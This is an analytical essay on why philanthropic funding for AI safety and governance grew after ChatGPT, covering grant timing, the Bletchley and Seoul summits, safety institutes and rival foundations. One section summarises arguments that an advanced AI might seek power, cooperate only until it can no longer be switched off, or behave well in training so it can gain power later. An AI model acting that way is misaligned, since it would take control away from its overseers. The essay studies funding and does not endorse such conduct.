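The interview appeared in April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution* describes Tallinn's investments as a way to get "a seat at the table" at companies that might take too much risk. If a seat did not give him enough influence, public rules were an obvious alternative. This reason would be based on evidence about what works rather than about how dangerous AI is. Tallinn did not say this was why his grants increased, so the connection is an inference.

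Tallinn's ether-linked pledge explains some of his giving. The pledge required at least $23.8 million, based on ether's 2023 low of $1,190.03. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 philanthropy overview* reports $44 million in grants, about $20 million more than the pledge required, and the price of ether cannot account for the difference.

Tallinn's published priorities also differ from Berger's reasoning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) presents them to applicants as guidance from the donor. They don't include a calculation of whether a dollar would do more good in another field. Someone who already considers AI the main threat to humanity has less need for that comparison.

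The Long-Term Future Fund gave the plainest financial reason. It raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available to projects concerned with the long-term future. By its own ratings, 28% of its grants from earlier that year would have failed the new standard (Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023)). Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in 2023. On 3 July the fund held about $993,000, roughly one month's spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

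After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both concluded that good projects would go without money, and both raised their standards. They responded differently to the higher value of additional funding because only Open Philanthropy had billions in reserve. It could plan to fill part of the gap, whereas the Long-Term Future Fund had to ask its donors for help.

Longview put more weight on speed. Its Emerging Challenges Fund, which pools small donations, offered donors a way to act on urgent opportunities "within days" (Longview). Open Philanthropy usually needed at least a month. In 2024 the fund gave $733,000 in emergency support to six European civil society groups working on the AI Act, more than half of the roughly $1.3 million in new grants it listed that year. It also gave $150,000 to Horizon and $50,000 for unofficial talks between America and China (Longview).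 The European grant is the clearest example here of funding prompted by a chance to act, since help with a law's text is of little use once the text is final.

### The arguments in print before ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy's arguments for funding AI governance were already several years old by November 2022. In notes to its 2020 post on governance grants, it referred readers to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, to Dafoe and to Karnofsky. Its priorities partly overlapped with Dafoe's.

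Bostrom had argued in 2013 that preventing existential catastrophes should be a global priority because they would destroy the whole future as well as the present. Even a small reduction in their probability could therefore be worth a great deal. His 2014 book Superintelligence explained why a very capable machine might be dangerous without any malice. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a machine with the wrong goal would have a reason to seek them. It might also cooperate only until people could no longer switch it off.

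Karnofsky used this worry to argue for philanthropy in 2016. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and said that few donors were preparing for it. Dafoe then argued that better engineering would not be enough, because competing companies or countries may cut corners on safety even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Each may be afraid to slow down alone. Preventing that requires rules or agreements, which is the central argument for funding governance as well as technical research.

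Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, set out the most explicit version of the argument in a 2021 report. He estimated the probability of six steps by 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- people can build AI systems that plan strategically and have advanced abilities (65%);
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%);
- systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
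- some systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%);
- this leaves humanity permanently without power (40%);
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about a 5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT.

New evidence can change the probabilities in the list while leaving the argument's six steps the same. If someone is impressed by chatbots and raises their estimate for the first step from 65% to 90%, and nothing else changes, the total rises from about 5% to 7%. Berger's change of mind about AI's importance seems to be a change of this sort. ChatGPT is much weaker evidence about the third step, because a chatbot that usually follows instructions does not settle whether a far more capable system would.

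### What 2023 added

The additions of 2023 fall under the same questions that the earlier writers had tried to answer.

| Question | Before November 2022 | Added in 2023 | Kind of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why might AI seek power? | Bostrom; Carlsmith's six steps | Carlsmith on AI that behaves well in training to gain power later | Argument, developing an older one |
| How soon and how fast? | Karnofsky's 10% within 20 years | More capable chatbots; Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might automate mental work | Evidence; argument |
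| Do experts take it seriously? | Surveys and individual warnings | Public statements by leading scientists | Evidence |
| Why would governments need to act? | Dafoe on competition | Proposals to license or test frontier models | Policy idea, with some new arguments |
| What could they control? | American limits on chip exports | Checks on the customers of computing providers | Policy idea |

The one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 gave no reasons for its conclusion. It was persuasive because of who signed it, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI. Experts' beliefs give an outsider some evidence about the danger, but Open Philanthropy could have learned little from the statement, because it knew the underlying arguments well and had paid for much of the work on them. The statement probably mattered more because it made officials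 willing to listen, which gave the funder a chance to act.

GovAI's 2023 paper on regulating frontier models comes closer to a new argument. GovAI calls it one of the earliest and most thorough cases for such regulation, with the disadvantages included, and witnesses cited it to both houses of Congress (GovAI). The argument starts from three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model after release, and a model can spread quickly once someone steals or publishes it. Rules that apply only to harmful uses may therefore come too late, so a regulator may need to examine the model before release.

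This was an argument about how to respond to the danger. Few people had needed it earlier, when most proposals for regulating AI, such as the first draft of the EU's AI Act, dealt with particular uses.

Research on computing power followed a similar course. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a June 2023 discussion with Heim, a GovAI researcher, covers why governments might focus on computing hardware and where that approach is weak. Officials can count chips and deny people access to them much more easily than they can control ideas or data, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. Control over chips could let governments see who is training large models, direct computing power towards useful research, or enforce a ban. It could also threaten privacy and give a few officials or firms too much power.

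GovAI also studied what happens as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. A rule that covers models above a fixed amount of computing power will miss some that are as capable as those it originally covered. But the largest developers can use the same improvements to build even stronger models, so they will probably find new dangers first. That gives regulators a reason to watch them closely and use the time before others catch up. Controlling access to chips was not a new idea in 2023, since America had restricted chip exports to China before ChatGPT, but the work on customer checks and the effects of efficiency made it more precise.

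These proposals may have mattered more to a governance funder than another argument that AI is dangerous. A convincing case for a particular rule could remove the uncertainty about whether it would help or harm, which had held Muehlhauser back in 2020. But there is little evidence that any proposal did this. His 12 ideas of April 2023 were still tentative, and many of GovAI's papers came out later that year. The proposals had become clearer, but the funder did not report that its doubts about them had gone away.

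Open Philanthropy looked for arguments that might change its views. In March 2023 it launched a contest for essays on when advanced AI might arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe, with individual prizes of up to $50,000 (Open Philanthropy (2023)). It awarded $225,000 in total that August, according to its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). Yet in the March 2024 review, Berger mentioned the contest only to show that grantees disagreed with the funder. He listed Carlsmith's and Davidson's reports in an appendix of staff publications and did not connect either one with the decision to spend more. If Open Philanthropy had found a decisive new argument, it would have had good reason to say so in that review.

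### Were these the real reasons?

A funder can explain a decision honestly without including the deciding reason. Open Philanthropy's staff, for instance, set its new bar by ranking old grants, comparing several possible budgets and reaching broad agreement with "a heavy dose of intuition", not by deriving it from the logarithmic formula. They had tried more formal estimates of value per dollar but did not trust the results enough to follow them. The formula explains why FTX's collapse was a reason to give more, but it probably did not determine how much.

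Berger also wrote for several audiences. After months of press questions about Open Philanthropy's influence, it was safer to explain its funding by the good an additional dollar could do than by a wish to shape legislation. The Long-Term Future Fund described its shortage while asking for money, and Longview stressed its speed to people deciding whether to donate. These explanations may well be accurate, but each funder had an incentive to choose ones that suited its purpose.

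Donors can have reasons that staff do not publish. Berger noted that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved and that their views would now influence some decisions staff used to make alone. Later in 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas of grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. The March review gives Berger's own view of how important AI had become, but not the views of Tuna and Moskovitz, who had the final say.

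Even specialists who evaluate funders rely on private information. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, used confidential documents, including the reasoning behind a selection of grants, before Giving What We Can recommended the fund. Outsiders have only the public reasons, but they can check those reasons against the grants. For example, if easier politics had been Open Philanthropy's main reason, governance funding should have grown at least as fast as funding for technical research. Technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, but no published figure shows that governance grants grew as fast.

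## How far did the summits and government safety institutes draw the money?

Open Philanthropy had already made large grants to Horizon, RAND and GovAI by November 2023, when the first AI summit took place and the first safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) were set up. This timing suggests that a more favorable political climate did not prompt the spending, though a donor may also fund work because it expects politics to change soon.

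### How a policy window opens

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments ignore a problem for years and then suddenly act on it. He studied the American federal government and described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another.

In the problem stream, policymakers notice that something is wrong. Their attention often jumps after a dramatic event, but it tends to last only if the event confirms a worry they already had. The policy stream consists of proposals, which researchers, congressional staff and interest groups revise until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. In the politics stream, an election or a change in the public mood gives those in power a reason to act. A policy window opens when the three streams meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, add that most windows close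 before anyone uses them.

Attention can shift in a week, but a serious proposal takes far longer to develop, so somebody has to prepare solutions before there is demand for them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs and defined them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas" (quoted in Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*). They circulate drafts, testify at hearings and wait. Jeff Alstott of RAND did much the same with a licensing plan in 2023.

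A donor who accepts this account has two reasons to fund policy work. One is to prepare people and proposals before a policy window opens, as Open Philanthropy did with its founding grant to CSET. The other is to help those people use the window once it opens.

A theory that allows for both reasons is hard to test because it can fit a grant made on almost any date. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge a related complaint in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, that researchers who use Kingdon's vocabulary often mean different things by it. It is easier to test the narrower claim that particular events in 2023 and 2024 led funders to make grants they would not otherwise have made.

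### From ChatGPT to Seoul

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause on 22 March 2023, and a month later the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI on 30 May. On 7 June Britain said it would host a summit.

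President Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October. The summit began two days later at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. That week Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and America announced its own institute within the government's standards agency. Japan launched one in February 2024.

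At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for risk, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks.

Of the two main institutes, Britain's started with the taskforce's £100 million, or about $125 million, while America's had about $10 million in 2024. The British sum was meant to last more than a year, so the difference in annual funding was smaller.

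The table sets Open Philanthropy's larger governance grants with known dates beside these events.

| Period | Events | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to January 2023 | ChatGPT | CAIS, $5.2 million; Horizon, $11.8 million |
| February to April 2023 | Pause letter; British taskforce | RAND, $5.5 million; Epoch AI, $6.9 million; CAIS, $4.0 million |
| May to September 2023 | Extinction statement; Britain announces a summit | GovAI, $3.0 million |
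| October 2023 | Executive order | RAND, $10.5 million; CAIS exit grant, $1.9 million |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Bletchley summit; British, American and Japanese institutes; Seoul summit | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), $3.8 million in two grants; RAND, $2.5 million; Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, $0.7 million |

Grants up to October 2023 total about $49 million, and those between the Bletchley and Seoul summits total about $7 million. The first period is longer, but its monthly average was still about four times as high, at $4 million against $1 million. If CNAS's three-year grant of $8.3 million also fell between the summits, the later total would rise to about $15 million, but the monthly average would still be lower than in the first period. RAND received a further $10 million for biosecurity in May 2023, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers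 took over Washington*, and including it would widen the gap.

This list shows no sign of a rush to spend after Bletchley, but it is incomplete and covers only one funder, and a single large award could change the comparison.

### When did Open Philanthropy decide to fund Horizon?

The $11.8 million for Horizon is the largest grant in the table. Its official date is January 2023, so at first it looks like a very quick reaction to ChatGPT.

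Horizon already had the money by then. Its 2022 tax return, republished on the website Civic Intelligence, shows $11,807,331 in cash on 31 December and only $195 still owed to it. Its income for the year was $11,937,990, which is exactly the sum of two gifts in Grantable's list of donors, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The public return omits donors' names, so the match depends on the amounts, but a coincidence to the dollar is very unlikely.

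After ChatGPT's release, 31 days remained in the year for Open Philanthropy to investigate and approve the grant and for Good Ventures to complete its legal checks and send the money. An investigation alone usually takes one to three months, so this one almost certainly began before the release, though Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the start date.

The size of the gift also suggests that it had been planned for some time. Horizon had two employees and spent $222,005 in 2022, so it ended the year holding more than 50 times its annual spending. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $2.9 million for the pilot fellowship in January 2022. ChatGPT therefore explains little or none of the fourfold increase from the pilot grant to the next one, although the larger grant may have had to last for more years.

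### Which grants could have been responses?

The same reasoning applies to the other grants. CAIS's $5.2 million grant is dated the month ChatGPT was released, so the investigation must have started earlier. A typical investigation for the three April 2023 grants would have begun between January and March. By then staff knew about ChatGPT and perhaps the pause letter, but not the British taskforce.

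RAND's October 2023 grant is more ambiguous. If the funder's investigation took the usual time, it began between July and September, after Britain had announced the summit but before Biden signed the executive order. RAND was advising the White House, so its staff knew an order was coming, and a funder can respond to an event it expects. The stated uses of the money, such as training and research on China, are weaker evidence of a link to the summit, because RAND would not have needed them for an event a few weeks away.

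Two grants from early 2024 fit the political explanation better. Open Philanthropy probably considered its $3 million grant to IAPS between October and December 2023, as governments were announcing their institutes. A month later it gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $713,000 to develop risk management frameworks and analyse AI standards, which is close to the work of the agency that houses the American institute. But Open Philanthropy had already supported the Berkeley group in April 2022, so even here the new institute may have affected only the size or details of the grant.

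### Governments that needed staff and advice

Governments can attract donors' money without a summit. Politico reports that both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network in Washington attributed it largely to the government's shortage of technical staff. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not say how much the organization had spent on Horizon's fellows since the pilot, because the figure was "in flux" and would depend on how many fellows and host offices chose to extend for another year.

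When a congressional office kept its fellow for a second year, the donor paid another year's salary. Publicity about AI gave offices more reason to keep their fellows, and it probably increased the number of offices that wanted one.

However, the shortage predated ChatGPT, and the pilot fellowship was meant to ease it. ChatGPT seems to have increased demand for a service the funder was already expanding. The added demand could explain some of the later growth in fellowships, but not the decision to build a programme.

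### Governments that needed tests

The clearest link between the institutes and philanthropic money is in testing. In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One for agents might give a model a command line, ask it to break into a practice computer, and record how far it gets.

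The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon using some of these benchmarks to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. The sum was two and a half times the American institute's budget for the year and more than half of the $46 million that Open Philanthropy's technical team spent in 2024.

An institute that tests models needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, because better models soon get nearly everything right on the old ones. The American institute could not have paid for many itself with $10 million. Donors can also fund a university group faster than most governments can. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $863,143 for a benchmark of how well AI can do AI research, although that grant may not be part of the $25 million.

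Open Philanthropy was in effect paying for part of the British institute's technical work. One of its grantees, Arcadia Impact, had a team of software engineers who designed tests for the institute and worked on its platform for tests that outsiders contribute.

The institutes did not necessarily cause the spending, since they may have adopted tests that donors would have paid for anyway. When Berger described Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmark proposals, he said its purpose was to understand the "onslaught" of new models and tools, and he did not mention governments. Companies wanted the tests too, and the funder's own staff needed to know what AI could do.

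Even so, the prospect of official use made such tools more valuable. A benchmark that a government runs before a model's release could lead a company to add safeguards, which one read only by academics may not do. A funder that compares the expected benefits of its grants probably took this into account. But the money came from the technical programme, so it explains little of the growth in governance grants.

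### Proof that policy was possible

In March 2024 Berger cited new laws, summits and institutes as evidence that donors could now achieve more in AI policy. He seemed to imply that Bletchley helped persuade Open Philanthropy to double its spending on catastrophic risks.

The same review makes this less likely. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to run its work on lead poisoning, but it put off the search until it had decided how to divide its money between global health and catastrophic risks. It gave the lead-poisoning programme its own budget in about September, so it had probably settled the division, at least in outline, before the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the launch of the institutes.

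By September, Britain had already announced its taskforce and its summit, and the Senate was holding meetings on AI, so those developments could have influenced the decision. The institutes probably could not have influenced it, and Berger may have listed them in 2024 because they were the best available evidence for a judgement he and his colleagues had made the year before. The institutes could still have made staff more willing to approve particular policy grants.

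### Funded people helped to create the institutes

The grants could also have influenced the summits. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to the British summit and the executive order, and that policymakers would have been "slower to act" without its earlier work. He did not say which grantees had shaped the summit or how, and he called the funder's role in the year's main events "sometimes modest".

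An outside account, published by Politico in October 2023, goes further. It reported that researchers with links to effective altruism and a focus on long-term risks "now largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The claim is sweeping, and a critic's article is no more neutral on this point than a funder's review.

Individual careers give firmer evidence. In April 2024 the American government named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, an Open Philanthropy grantee. In Britain, Markus Anderljung of GovAI had advised the Cabinet Office on regulating AI. Both governments drew on a small group of specialists, many of whose work the same donor had funded, though neither case means that a grant created an institute.

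This fits Kingdon's account well. Policymakers stay focused on a problem partly because they know that someone has a solution, so a donor who funds solutions can help a policy window open and stay open. When officials in 2023 asked what a government could do about dangerous models, people were ready to propose testing them.

The order of events doesn't show that grants helped bring about the summit, even in the case of CAIS, the most suggestive example. Open Philanthropy funded CAIS in November 2022 and April 2023, CAIS published the extinction statement on 30 May, and Britain announced the summit eight days later. But Britain had already set up its taskforce in April, and eight days is very little time to plan an international summit. The same caution applies to treating a grant as a response to an event merely because it came later.

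If grantees helped bring about the summits, Berger's argument about tractability is partly circular. The summits showed that policy could change, but some of that change would have come from the funder's earlier grants. The funder would still have a sensible reason to give more, because success with earlier grants should raise its estimate of what the next one can do. But this is different from giving more because an outside event created an opportunity for everyone.

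Success did not always bring more money, either: CAIS received its exit grant a month before Bletchley.

### Did public money replace philanthropy?

The new institutes might have given donors a reason to spend less. According to one count of public funding records, government money for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its government entries total about $339 million by mid-2026. The largest are $159 million for the British institute, including a later research programme, and $74 million for the British research agency ARIA. Canada's institute accounts for $36.5 million and America's for $10 million.

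When government funding overtook philanthropy depends heavily on how one counts Britain's $125 million. Open Philanthropy's public database, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together account for about $80 million in AI safety grants in 2023. If all of the British money belongs to that year, governments were well ahead. If Britain took two years to spend it, the annual figure is about $62 million, and that budget alone was less than the three funders gave. Most of the other public money came in 2024 or later.

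The count also misses much of the philanthropy. It lists about $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy over more than a decade, whereas Coefficient Giving reports $519 million in AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 alone, more than all the government money in the count. Governments became major funders in 2023, but they probably did not overtake private donors for long, if at all.

In AI governance, government and philanthropic money mostly paid for different things. The safety institutes hired civil servants, bought computing power and funded technical research. They were unlikely to pay an independent think tank to criticise government policy or draft a bill for the opposition. Donors could fund both, within the limits that tax law sets on lobbying.

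Government money was most likely to replace donors' money in testing, where both were paying for similar work. Under Open Philanthropy's logarithmic rule, if donors spend $200 million a year in a field and governments add $50 million for the same purposes, the next dollar is worth 200 ÷ 250, or 80%, of what it was before. A donor who follows the rule should then be somewhat less willing to give.

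That effect, if there was one, was too weak to stop the growth. Open Philanthropy spent its $25 million on benchmarks in the year after the British and American institutes opened, and it later made large grants for other kinds of monitoring. When Berger discussed whether AI risk was still neglected, he mentioned the lack of other philanthropic money but not public budgets. He may have thought the institutes made private grants more valuable, because a good test is more useful when a government has the staff to run it.

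### What the dates can settle

Open Philanthropy had almost certainly decided on Horizon's $11.8 million before ChatGPT's release, so no summit, letter or institute can have prompted it. The same goes for CAIS's grant of November 2022. Together these make up about a third of the pre-Bletchley money in the table.

A grant made after an event is much harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy lifted its pause on new commitments early in 2023, so the three April grants may be a backlog rather than a reaction to public alarm. The funder was also recovering from its losses on Meta shares and replacing some of the money lost when FTX collapsed. All of this happened in the same few months as the open letters.

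The low spending between Bletchley and Seoul does not prove that the summits had no effect, because the shortage of grantmakers may have delayed Open Philanthropy's response until 2025. But if an effect can take two years to appear, many other events could also be causes.

A comparison with biosecurity would help show how far the summits drew the money. The two programmes shared a main donor and a shortage of staff, and both lost FTX as a funder, but biosecurity had no equivalent of Bletchley. If grants for AI governance grew much faster than biosecurity grants from late 2023, the political opening would explain the growth better than the funder's finances. Rapid progress in AI could produce the same difference, so the comparison should also include technical safety research, which was exposed to the same progress but depended less on politics. The most direct evidence would be Open Philanthropy's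 internal case for each grant, with the date of the first conversation and the reasons staff gave at the time.

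## Did foundations with other concerns about AI spend more as well?

Foundations that worry about discrimination, lost jobs or the power of technology companies offer another comparison with the existential-risk funders. They read the same news about ChatGPT and dealt with the same politicians, but had much less reason to change their plans when FTX failed. If they also began to spend more on AI policy in 2023, the cause was probably something both groups could see. If only the existential-risk funders spent more, their own finances or beliefs would be a better explanation.

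These foundations had funded work on AI before ChatGPT. By 2017, a joint MIT and Harvard programme on AI ethics had raised $26 million from donors including the Knight Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. In 2021 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru started an institute to study AI's effects on marginalised groups, with $3.7 million from five foundations. Both sums are smaller than the $55 million that Open Philanthropy gave CSET in 2019.

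Grants picked up after ChatGPT's release. *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, July 2023) reported an "uptick" but gave no total. In May 2023, the Knight Foundation promised Georgetown, the university that houses CSET, $30 million for an institute on ethical technology that would inform policymakers. A gift that large usually takes many months to arrange, so Knight may well have started work on it before ChatGPT's release, as Open Philanthropy did with Horizon's grant.

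### The $200 million announced with Kamala Harris

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* lists them as Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Heising-Simons, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund.

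The foundations adopted five priorities that Harris had set out: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, strengthening workers' position, making AI companies more accountable, and developing international rules. At least three of these involve AI governance. The second also covers computer science education and the development of new technology, so an unknown part of the $200 million had little to do with policy.

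It is doubtful how much of the money was new. The White House's *ICYMI* called the pledge "unprecedented", but MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* said the members were "already investing" more than $200 million in the five priorities. Ford described the examples in the joint announcement as ongoing work that built on years of investment, and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun making grants.

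MacArthur had no reason to understate its generosity, so its wording is probably more accurate. The announcement seems to have combined existing programmes with some planned grants and a promise to coordinate. The foundations didn't say how much each would give or over what period, and nobody seems to have published a total of what they eventually paid. A better test would be to use their tax returns to compare each foundation's AI grants in 2022 with those in 2024.

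One identifiable part came a month later, when Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for work on generative AI and counted it towards the White House initiative. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) called it the first of the money "out the door", which fits the other accounts only if it means the first newly announced grants. Even if all $30 million was new, it was at most 15% of the total.

### Humanity AI

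In October 2025, ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other members are Ford, Kapor, Mozilla and Packard, which also took part in the 2023 commitment, and the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment.

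Humanity AI's members fund work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. According to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, each member makes "aligned" grants from its own budget in at least one of these areas, and members also fund work through a pool that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages.

In May 2026 the pooled fund Humanity AI announced more than $18 million in new grants, but it had awarded only $8 million of this, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call, with applications accepted until 21 October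 (Humanity AI, 2026).

MacArthur has separately listed $10 million in aligned grants. The three largest, at $2 million each, went to the AI Now Institute for work on national security, the Brookings Institution for advice to policymakers, and the London School of Economics for a forum on AI and social science (MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*).

These awards total $18 million, less than 4% of the $500 million. At an even pace, the members would have granted about $100 million in the first year. They probably granted well over $18 million, because that sum leaves out the other nine members' aligned grants.

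MacArthur calls the $500 million "new investments", but aligned grants make the claim hard to check. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year, or about $800 million for Ford, which has a $16 billion endowment. An equal share of Humanity AI would cost Ford $10 million a year. Ford could easily find $10 million in grants on democracy or labor that now involve AI but that it would have made anyway.

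Some of the recipients had received money from these foundations before. AI Now was among the groups in Omidyar's 2023 announcement, and Ford, MacArthur and Kapor had helped to start Gebru's institute, which received $500,000 from the pool. AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center each received both an aligned grant from MacArthur and a grant from the pool. The grants to earlier recipients may still have been new money, but the foundations would need to publish their earlier AI spending to show this.

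The best evidence of new money is the arrival of new donors. Omidyar's departing chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said his successor, Michele Jawando, had brought in funders that had been less active on AI, such as Doris Duke and Lumina (Broadband Breakfast, *New CEO at Omidyar Network*, 2026). By contrast, most existential-risk funding in mid-2026 still came from donors who had supported the field for years.

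### Funders who also want more AI

Omidyar Network makes grants and invests for profit. Part of its $30 million funded AI Now's research on concentrated power in the technology industry, efforts by the AFL-CIO, a federation of American unions, to bring workers' experiences to legislators, and proposals for publicly owned alternatives to commercial AI. Another part went to venture capital funds that back companies using AI in medical diagnosis, chip design and battery development. Omidyar can therefore gain from the growth of AI while paying for campaigns to regulate it, much as Tallinn could with shares in Anthropic.

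Omidyar's spending does not seem to have grown sharply afterwards. In March 2026 the Associated Press still put its generative AI portfolio at $30 million, the amount it had called "initial" more than two years before. That figure may leave out other AI work, such as its part in a $25 million commitment in California.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt have given more, but mostly to science. Their organisation Schmidt Futures committed $125 million to AI research and, in 2022, $148 million to help postdoctoral researchers use AI in other sciences. Schmidt Sciences, another of their foundations, has added a $10 million programme of basic research on AI safety. These sums are little evidence of support for governance, and the largest was committed in a year when ChatGPT was public for only a month.

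The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which mainly helps charities and public bodies use AI, publishes annual figures, so it is more useful for seeing when spending changed. It lists $73.5 million in grants for 2024, and Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports just over $75 million for 2025. Its giving rose by about 2% in a year when Coefficient Giving's AI commitments doubled.

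### Did the two groups grow together?

The table compares the main sums. Only the last row is limited to governance.

| Funder | Amount | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten foundations, announced November 2023 | over $200 million, period not stated | Rights, public benefit, workers, accountability, international rules |
| Humanity AI, from October 2025 | $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year | Democracy, education, culture, jobs, security |
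| McGovern, 2025 | over $75 million | Use of AI by charities and public bodies |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security, recruitment and training |
| Coefficient's governance team, 2025 | over $140 million | AI governance and policy |

Humanity AI looks much larger than the 2023 commitment, but the growth in annual spending can't be calculated because the foundations didn't state a period for the earlier $200 million. If they meant to spend it over two years, they were already giving $100 million a year, the same rate as Humanity AI. If they meant four years, the annual rate has doubled. The membership has also changed, which makes the two commitments harder to compare.

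The ten foundations made their commitment in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and Open Philanthropy decided to expand that same year. The foundations' concerns had nothing to do with FTX, so public and political interest in AI may well have prompted both decisions. The evidence for this is weaker because neither the foundations' spending nor Open Philanthropy's clearly jumped that year.

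Coefficient's AI giving then grew rapidly in 2025 and 2026, whereas Humanity AI plans an average of $100 million a year across ten foundations. News about AI reached both groups, so it alone cannot explain why Coefficient's giving grew so much faster. Part of the reason may be that AI is a central cause for Coefficient but one of many for Ford or Mellon, so the same news could prompt a much larger response from Coefficient.

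The gap is narrower for governance alone. Of the $18 million in awards that Humanity AI and MacArthur have listed, about $8 million went to policy research or advocacy. If the whole initiative spent the same share on such work, it would provide roughly $44 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient's governance team directed in 2025. However, $18 million is a small sample for that estimate, and the other members may have quite different priorities.

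### Different reasons and different recipients

Politics directly influenced the foundations in at least two cases. The 2023 commitment adopted the vice president's list of priorities. *National Funders Commit $25M* (Kapor Foundation, Omidyar Network and San Francisco Foundation, May 2024) described the $25 million as a response to an order on generative AI that California's governor signed in September 2023.

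But the foundations did not always wait for a government that was ready to act. Omidyar's spokesperson told Axios that one reason for its $30 million was that Congress was stuck in "learning mode". Omidyar thus treated the lack of legislation as a reason to pay for pressure, whereas Berger had seen new laws and institutes as signs that money could achieve more. Humanity AI's founders argued that a handful of companies should not make the decisions about AI, and cited workers' fears of being replaced and artists' fears for their intellectual property. None of these reasons depends on estimating what an extra dollar would achieve in another field.

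The recipients differ as well. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offered $75,000 to $1 million for projects led by the people AI affects, such as workers who organise for enforceable standards on its use. It excluded projects that were primarily research, whereas Open Philanthropy's 2024 call had favoured experienced researchers. Advocates who complain that existential-risk funders prefer scholars might prefer Humanity AI's criteria, provided that their campaign is about schools, jobs or the arts.

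When a project relies on AI, Humanity AI also gives priority to models that anyone can download, whose supporters safety advocates had antagonised.

### When the comparison group is also a rival

The two groups of funders plainly influenced each other, which makes comparing them less informative. Omidyar commissioned focus groups in the autumn of 2023 to help choose its projects. The focus groups concluded that racial bias, deepfakes and intellectual property should come before existential risk, and Axios presented Omidyar's grants as an attempt to change the terms of the debate. If the prominence of existential-risk funders prompted some of Omidyar's spending, both groups' spending would have grown even without a shared cause.

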